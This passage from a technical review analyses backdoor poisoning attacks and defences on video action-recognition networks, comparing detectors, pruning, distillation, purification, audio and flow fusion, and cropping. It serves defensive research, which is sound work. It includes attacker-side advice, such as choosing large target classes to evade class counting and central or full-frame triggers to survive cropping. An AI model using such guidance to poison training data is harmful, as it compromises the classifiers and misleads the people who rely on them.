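Removing 30 of the 101 videos at random would catch about nine poisoned ones, so catching 12 is hardly better than chance. The patch was optimised to have a strong effect on I3D's features, which makes the attack powerful but also makes the altered videos easy to separate. The test slightly overstates how well the defence works, because the number of videos removed equals the number poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

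Zhao and colleagues answer that their attack still exceeds 40% ASR with less than 1% of the data poisoned. If they mean 1% of the whole training set, their main attack with 30 videos is already below that level, so the figure doesn't show how well the attack works once only one or two poisoned videos remain. They report no ASR after filtering and retraining.

### Why activation clustering differs between the studies

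The closest thing to a comparison of architectures is a test of activation clustering on UCF-101. In each pair of figures, the first is the share of poisoned videos the method caught, and the second is the share of clean videos it wrongly flagged.

| Trigger | Hammoud and colleagues, probably I3D | Li and colleagues, SlowFast |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 33.77% / 14.25% | 0.0% / 9.8% |
| SIG | 34.21% / 15.17% | 34.9% / 11.6% |
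| FTrojan | 34.12% / 13.00% | 0.0% / 8.7% |

BadNet and FTrojan seem much easier to detect in I3D than in SlowFast, but the results for SIG are almost equal. If SlowFast's features hid poisoned videos in general, SIG should also have been harder to detect in SlowFast. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiment, the method also missed every video with frame lag or motion blur.

The procedures differ in ways that could easily produce a zero. Hammoud and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of clean test videos. Li and colleagues had no such reference and assumed that the poisoned videos form the smaller cluster. That is false in their attack, where about 95% of the videos labelled as makeup are poisoned. If clustering separated the two groups perfectly, discarding the smaller cluster would remove the genuine makeup videos and keep all the poisoned ones. Since the smaller cluster can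 hold at most half the class, this rule could catch no more than about 53% of the poisoned videos on any network.

Spectral signatures has the same weakness. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the poisoned and clean groups are a distance $d$ apart along $u$, the class average lies closer to the larger group. Poisoned videos therefore score $(1-\varepsilon)^2d^2$ and clean ones $\varepsilon^2d^2$. With 30% poisoned, as in the I3D test, these scores are $0.49d^2$ and $0.09d^2$, and the filter removes the poisoned videos. With 95% poisoned, they are $0.0025d^2$ and $0.9025d^2$, and it removes the clean ones. The share of poisoned videos in the target class could therefore explain both the success on I3D and the failure on SlowFast.

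The two groups also trained their networks differently, poisoned different shares of the data and compressed the features in different ways, so their results don't support any conclusion about architecture. Both results are poor in practice because of the false alarms.

A defender with access to the training set could look for a backdoor by counting the videos in each class. After the attack by Li and colleagues, the makeup class has about 2,000 videos, while an average class has fewer than 100. Even poisoning only 1% of the training set would roughly double the size of the makeup class through relabelling. Counting works equally well for every architecture. However, it can't detect a clean-label attack, and an attacker could avoid it by choosing a target class that is already large.

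### Newer detectors

Among recent work, *Temporal Poisoning* comes closest to testing the same detectors on different architectures. It compares convolutional spiking networks with spiking transformers on three datasets, with three runs each. On N-MNIST, spectral signatures found the most concentrated trigger in the convolutional network but failed on the transformer. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, flagged the true target in two of three transformer runs and in none of the convolutional runs. It looks for a constant pattern, which cannot represent the timing trigger, so it had apparently found some other easy way to shift inputs into the target class.

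This shows that two detectors can rank the same two architectures in opposite orders. The cause is unclear because the feature vectors also differed in size, with 2,048 values for the convolutional network and 128 for the transformer, and the study draws no causal conclusion. Both models are spiking networks, so the result may not extend to TSM or I3D.

The same study built a detector that does not use the network. For each recording, it computes the share of events in each time step, then measures how concentrated the shares are, how much they differ from the average for clean recordings, and whether the profile has shifted in time. Its threshold comes from clean recordings alone. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it caught all recordings with the two stronger triggers and 93% to 94% of those with the time shift, regardless of the network. An attacker who knew which statistics it uses could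 try to preserve them.

Similar checks would be easy to write for ordinary video. A check for two identical frames in a row would detect a simple frame lag, and a check for average blue values that alternate from frame to frame would detect the flicker of Guo and colleagues. Re-encoded web videos may contain duplicate frames even without an attack, so the false-alarm rate would need measuring on real uploads.

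Other detectors from 2026 address different tasks. *BadAction* (2026) tested two detection methods, designed for image-generating diffusion models, on a backdoored generator of interactive video. With false alarms limited to 5%, the methods found 50% and 18% of the backdoored samples. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) examines an object detector's raw predictions before overlapping boxes are merged. A network that gives one label per clip has no merging step. The experiment was large, covering 288 models across two architectures and two datasets, and average detection accuracy was 96.99%.

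None of these studies tests the same detector on a frame-averaging network, TSM and a 3D network trained the same way. Such a test would need clips of equal length, the same poisoned videos and several clean models of each design to measure false alarms. The backdoors would also need to be similarly strong. If TSM had an ASR of 80% and I3D 99%, STRIP would probably catch more triggered videos on I3D simply because I3D's backdoor survives blending better.

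## Removing a backdoor, and designs that weaken a trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train a new model, but this requires a training set known to be clean. Repair methods instead use the finished model and a small set of trusted videos. Most of these methods come from image classification, so to use one on a video network, the developer has to decide which layers to change and how to handle the time dimension.

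### Four repairs on SlowFast

Li and colleagues tried four methods on SlowFast, with 20% of the whole UCF-101 training set poisoned.

Pruning relies on the backdoor using neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary inputs. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a defender who ranks neurons by their average activation on clean samples, then removes them, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Li and colleagues instead removed a fixed 10% of the neurons in SlowFast's layer 5, choosing those that seemed most likely to belong to the backdoor. If they number the layers as SlowFast's designers do, layer 5 is the last group of blocks before the final pooling.

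Neural attention distillation (NAD) begins by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on clean samples. This copy becomes the teacher. The defender then trains the original model to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where a layer responds strongly. A typical map sums the squared features over all channels:

$$A_{t,y,x} = \sum_c F_{c,t,y,x}^2 .$$

If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to a patch in the corner, the original model learns to respond less there too. Li and colleagues applied this to layers 2, 3 and 4. They don't explain how they treated the time index $t$, which image networks lack. Summing over $t$ gives a smaller map that shows where a layer responds but not when. *Temporal Poisoning* similarly points out that what a detector can pick up depends on the stage at which it collapses time.

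The third method retrains the model on reconstructed triggers. Li and colleagues added the triggers reconstructed by PT-RED to 30% of the defender's clean videos, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model. The model should then learn to classify a video of a cyclist correctly even when it contains the trigger. For video, the main choice is whether to let the reconstructed trigger vary over time.

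Decoupled training (DBD) replaces the original training, so it needs the poisoned training set. It first trains most of the network without labels, so the network cannot link the trigger to the target class at that stage. It then trains the final layers with labels, and finally fine-tunes the whole network on samples whose labels seem credible. Li and colleagues tested a simplified version without the last stage. They trained the network for five epochs to predict how far each video had been rotated, then trained only the final layers for another five to classify actions.

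Each cell in the table gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy.

| Trigger | No repair | Pruning | NAD | Reconstructed triggers | Simplified DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.6 / 83.5% | 61.7 / 83.0% | 98.3 / 82.2% | 49.3 / 77.4% | 99.7 / 31.8% |
| Blend | 99.4 / 83.3% | 92.9 / 83.1% | 99.9 / 64.5% | 84.9 / 77.8% | 99.6 / 39.4% |
| SIG | 99.9 / 83.8% | 96.8 / 83.4% | 99.9 / 80.1% | 22.9 / 80.8% | 99.9 / 37.2% |
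| WaNet | 95.3 / 82.0% | 89.7 / 80.8% | 2.1 / 80.5% | 1.1 / 80.8% | 50.1 / 46.9% |
| FTrojan | 83.4 / 76.6% | 8.0 / 79.7% | 1.2 / 83.1% | 0.7 / 75.8% | 68.7 / 22.2% |
| Fourier | 97.9 / 81.0% | 86.8 / 80.8% | 86.1 / 75.4% | 97.9 / 81.0% | 97.3 / 41.9% |

Pruning lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but it removes only the FTrojan backdoor, which was already the weakest. The BadNet patch still succeeds on about six videos in ten after pruning.

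NAD removes WaNet and FTrojan almost completely but hardly affects BadNet. Against Blend, it lowers clean accuracy by 19 points without weakening the backdoor. Since the original model learns to imitate the teacher, NAD should work only if fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report the teacher's ASR, so the failures could come from the fine-tuning or from the distillation.

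Retraining on reconstructed triggers gives the lowest ASR for every trigger except the Fourier one. The Fourier figures exactly match those of the unrepaired model, although retraining changed clean accuracy by 0.8 to 6.1 points for every other trigger. Li and colleagues may have skipped retraining for the Fourier trigger because PT-RED hadn't flagged the target class. If so, the 97.9% ASR is due to failed detection, and they didn't test whether retraining works against this trigger.

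DBD's poor results may come largely from the simplification. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is the complexity of video models and datasets, but predicting rotation may actually teach the network to detect the trigger. Their BadNet patch is a white square in the top right corner of every poisoned video. Rotating the video moves the square to another corner, so its position reveals the angle. Blend's cartoon cat also reveals the angle, because it has a right way up. When training on labels begins, the network may already have features for the trigger, so the final layers would only have to connect them to the target class. The omitted last stage would have filtered out suspicious labels.

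The label-free task also has to suit the architecture. Any design can learn to recognise rotation, because a single frame is enough. Predicting whether a video plays forwards or backwards would train temporal filters in TSM or I3D, but a network that averages frame scores could not learn this task.

### What pruning removes

Applying a single pruning rate to SlowFast does not determine how many neurons each pathway loses. In the ResNet-50 version, the last group of blocks outputs 2,048 channels in the Slow pathway and 256 in the Fast pathway. Pruning ten per cent of these channels, about 230, by a ranking across both pathways could therefore remove most of the Fast pathway's channels or none of them. Pruning each pathway separately would help show where the network detects a given trigger. TSM raises a different problem, because removing a channel before a shift also removes the information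 that neighbouring frames receive through it.

Pruning did worse when Hammoud and colleagues tested it on Kinetics-Sounds, probably with an I3D model. They removed the least active neurons until clean accuracy fell to chance, but the ASR stayed very high for both image and natural triggers. They see this as a sign that image defences don't work well on video.

The ASR at the end of that test may not show whether the network still detects the trigger, because a network that has lost most of its neurons may assign every video to the same class. If that class is the target, the ASR is 100% and clean accuracy is at chance level. This is plausible after an attack that relabels 10% of the training set and so makes the target class unusually large. Counting the trigger-free videos that the pruned network assigns to the target class would show whether this happened. The earlier part of the test is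 stronger evidence against pruning, since the ASR didn't fall while the network could still recognise some actions.

The two pruning tests differ in dataset, poisoning rate and method of choosing neurons, as well as in network, so they don't show that SlowFast is easier to repair than I3D.

### Repair without reconstructing a trigger

More recent methods avoid the expensive search for a trigger. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, observed that backdoored networks settle in sharper minima than clean ones, meaning that small changes to the weights increase the loss more. They therefore fine-tune the model on clean data towards a flatter region by minimising

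$$L(\theta) + \eta_F \operatorname{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar{F}_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar{\theta}_i)^2 .$$

$L$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\theta$ and $\bar{\theta}$ are the new and old weights. The trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, measures sharpness. The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean videos, and $\bar{F}$ measures how much each weight matters. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the balance between the terms.

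A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which set the strength of patterns the layer already contains. In a 2D layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and a 5 × 5 kernel, that means adjusting 256 singular values instead of 819,200 weights. A 3 × 3 × 3 layer with the same channels has 884,736 weights but still only 256 singular values. Unlike in a trigger search, the number of values to adjust therefore doesn't grow when the clip gets longer or the kernel gains a time dimension.

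Karim and colleagues compared eight repair methods on a UCF-101 model with an ASR of 81.3%. The methods reduced the ASR to between 12.1% (their own method) and 26.9% (NAD), and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 to 7.3 points. On HMDB-51, the ASR fell from 80.2% to between 9.0% and 23.1%. One of the eight, I-BAU, reduced the ASR on UCF-101 to 20.4%, although Li and colleagues and Hammoud and colleagues had both ruled it out as too resource-intensive for video.

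These results look much better than those on SlowFast, but they probably come from a different design. The unrepaired models' clean accuracies, 75.6% on UCF-101 and 45.0% on HMDB-51, are close to the 76.6% and 45.3% that Zhao and colleagues reported for their network with an LSTM, so Karim and colleagues probably used a similar 2D network. The ASRs are also close to those of Zhao and colleagues' optimised patch. If Karim and colleagues used that patch, the drop to 12.1% would suggest that most of the patch's success depended on poisoning, or that small changes to the weights can disrupt it. NAD's better result here can't be attributed to the LSTM, because the attack and the amount of poisoning probably differ too.

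The same group also developed a repair that leaves the weights unchanged. In Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, the defender blends pairs of clean samples and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

The defender then uses these blends to train one multiplier per neuron, with a value between a lower limit and 1, to suppress neurons that contribute to the backdoor. The paper reports that one sample per class can be enough, which would be 101 videos for UCF-101. Its evaluation includes action recognition.

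In theory, the loss on blended samples is at least as large as the loss on correctly labelled samples with a sufficiently small trigger, so reducing the loss on blended samples should limit the loss on triggered ones. The proof covers fully connected networks with two classes, so it applies only loosely to I3D or TSM. Blending also imitates temporal triggers such as frame lag poorly, since two blended clips rarely contain a frozen frame.

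The type of convolution affects how selectively a multiplier can weaken a filter's response. In I3D, one multiplier scales a filter's response to both space and time, so the defender can't weaken the response to flicker without also weakening the response to shape. R(2+1)D and S3D have separate neurons for the spatial and temporal convolutions, so the defender can scale each separately. Comparing S3D with I3D would show whether this makes temporal backdoors easier to remove.

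Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor from other kinds of video model. *BadVideo* (2025) planted a backdoor in a text-to-video model, then fine-tuned the model for up to 100 epochs on clean data amounting to 10% of the original training set. The ASR stayed above 80% for every target tested. A generator has a different training objective and no class scores, so this doesn't overturn the results for action classifiers.

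The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends that defences for video tasks take time into account, and that classifier defences be tested against attackers who know about them. The second recommendation also applies to design choices that happen to weaken a trigger, because an attacker who knows the design may be able to choose a different trigger.

### Adding sound

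A classifier that uses both video and audio can resist a trigger that is only in the video, depending on how it combines the two. Hammoud and colleagues tested this on Kinetics-Sounds. In late fusion, a video network and an audio network each compute class scores, which the software then combines. In early fusion, the software joins the features from both networks into one vector, and a new classifier learns from that vector.

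| Poisoned input | ASR with late fusion | ASR with early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only, eight triggers | 63.4% to 75.1% | 98.2% to 99.8% |
| Audio only, two triggers | 71.0% to 77.9% | 92.2% to 93.7% |
| Both | 99.3% to 100% | 99.8% to 100% |

With late fusion, the clean audio network's scores still count towards the result. Suppose the software adds the two networks' scores. If the video network scores the target class higher than the true class by $m_v$, and the audio network scores the true class higher by $m_a$, the target class can win only if $m_v > m_a$. Early fusion removes this obstacle because the final classifier presumably trains on the poisoned examples too, so it can learn that the trigger's features predict the target class whatever the sound. If the owner trained the final classifier on trusted data instead, early fusion might also offer some protection.

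The audio network blocked a quarter to more than a third of the attacks, even though its clean accuracy was only 49.21%. It can block an attack by giving a high score to a class that is neither the correct one nor the target. If the combined prediction is then that class, it is wrong, but the attack still counts as a failure. The lower ASR therefore doesn't show how many triggered videos the classifier labelled correctly.

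The weak audio network also made late fusion slightly less accurate than I3D alone. Without poisoning, late fusion scored 80.25%, I3D alone scored 81.41%, and early fusion scored 84.72%. A better audio network would probably improve accuracy, and it might block more attacks if it gave the true class a larger margin.

An attacker who can also alter the sound doesn't face this obstacle, as the last row of the table shows. Someone who uploads poisoned videos to the web usually controls both the picture and the sound. Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion for a narrower case where the owner outsources the expensive video network and trains the audio network in-house. Even then, an outside trainer could produce a video network with scores large enough to outweigh the audio network's. Averaging probabilities instead would limit each network's influence, but an audio network with no strong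 prediction would rarely change the result when the video network gives one class a 99% probability.

Late fusion protects a classifier only when at least one of its networks hasn't learned the backdoor, so fusing two video networks wouldn't help if both were trained on the same poisoned videos. TSM and I3D each had an ASR above 97% for every trigger in the direct comparison, so averaging their scores would usually still give the target class.

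### Adding optical flow

Optical flow estimates how far each point moves from one frame to the next. Many video classifiers use a second network that receives this motion instead of colour. Zhao and colleagues added their optimised patch to the colour frames, computed optical flow from the altered videos, and averaged the predictions of two I3D networks. They altered 70% of the videos in the target class.

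The ASR was 68.5% for the colour network, 15.2% for the flow network and 54.7% for the two combined. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between colour and flow. They optimised the patch to affect a network that receives colour, so its effect on the estimated motion was incidental. The result shows that the flow network resists this patch, but it is weaker evidence that the network resists backdoors in general. Without a clean flow network for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 15.2% comes from poisoning.

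Other triggers could have the opposite effect. The usual starting point for estimating flow is that a moving point keeps its brightness, which gives

$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical motion, $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the changes in brightness across the picture, and $I_t$ is the change over time. A patch that stays the same in every frame has $I_t = 0$, so the estimated motion inside it should be close to zero. That makes it hard to notice in a still scene but noticeable when the camera moves. Frame lag makes the flow zero across the whole picture, which even a network that processes each flow image separately could detect.

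Optical flow would thus make it easier for a 2D network to learn a frame-lag backdoor, because the flow algorithm compares frames before the network receives its input. An attacker who knew the classifier used flow could choose a trigger that also changes the motion consistently. Optimising a patch for both networks would be harder than for colour alone, since the attacker would also have to account for the flow algorithm. Zhao and colleagues tested neither option.

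### Cropping and frame sampling

Ordinary data augmentation, which Zhao and colleagues describe as randomly sampling, cropping or rotating frames, can remove a trigger by accident. With 30% of the target class altered, augmentation reduced the attack success rate of their optimised patch on I3D from 82.2% to 56.3%.

They argue that an attacker can easily compensate by poisoning more videos. Their results make this doubtful, because without augmentation the ASR fell when they altered much more than 30% of the class. Augmentation might raise the best poisoning rate, since some altered videos then reach the network without a complete patch, but they don't report testing this.

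How much cropping helps depends on where the trigger is. If a UCF-101 frame is enlarged to 341 × 256 pixels and randomly cropped to 224 × 224, the crop can start at 118 horizontal and 33 vertical positions, which gives 3,894 possible crops. Only one contains the whole of a patch in the extreme bottom right corner. But every crop contains the central area, 107 pixels wide and 192 high, and part of any trigger that covers the whole frame, such as SIG's stripes. An attacker who knows about the cropping can therefore avoid most of its effect by using a central or full-frame trigger. This applies equally to 2D and 3D networks that use the same crops.

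Changes in the trigger's size may be harder to avoid. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, a specially trained BadNet backdoor in SAM2 withstood common changes in appearance but weakened when the trigger was heavily covered or much smaller. The test was on segmentation, but an action classifier that reduces large uploads to a low resolution could also lose a small trigger patch.

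Li and colleagues tested a mild form of frame sampling on S3D by adding the Fourier trigger to 32-frame videos and then reducing them to 16 frames. The ASR was 96.36%, compared with 96.9% for 32 frames, and clean accuracy was 90.98%. If they kept every second frame, the small drop in ASR is unsurprising, because most of the trigger's energy is in the first three and last two frames, and the reduced clip would always contain two or three of these in the same positions. Random sampling from a longer video would be a harder test, because the network would receive a different part of the trigger on each pass. They reported the 16-frame test only for S3D, so it is unknown whether the ASR would remain as high on TSM or a transformer.
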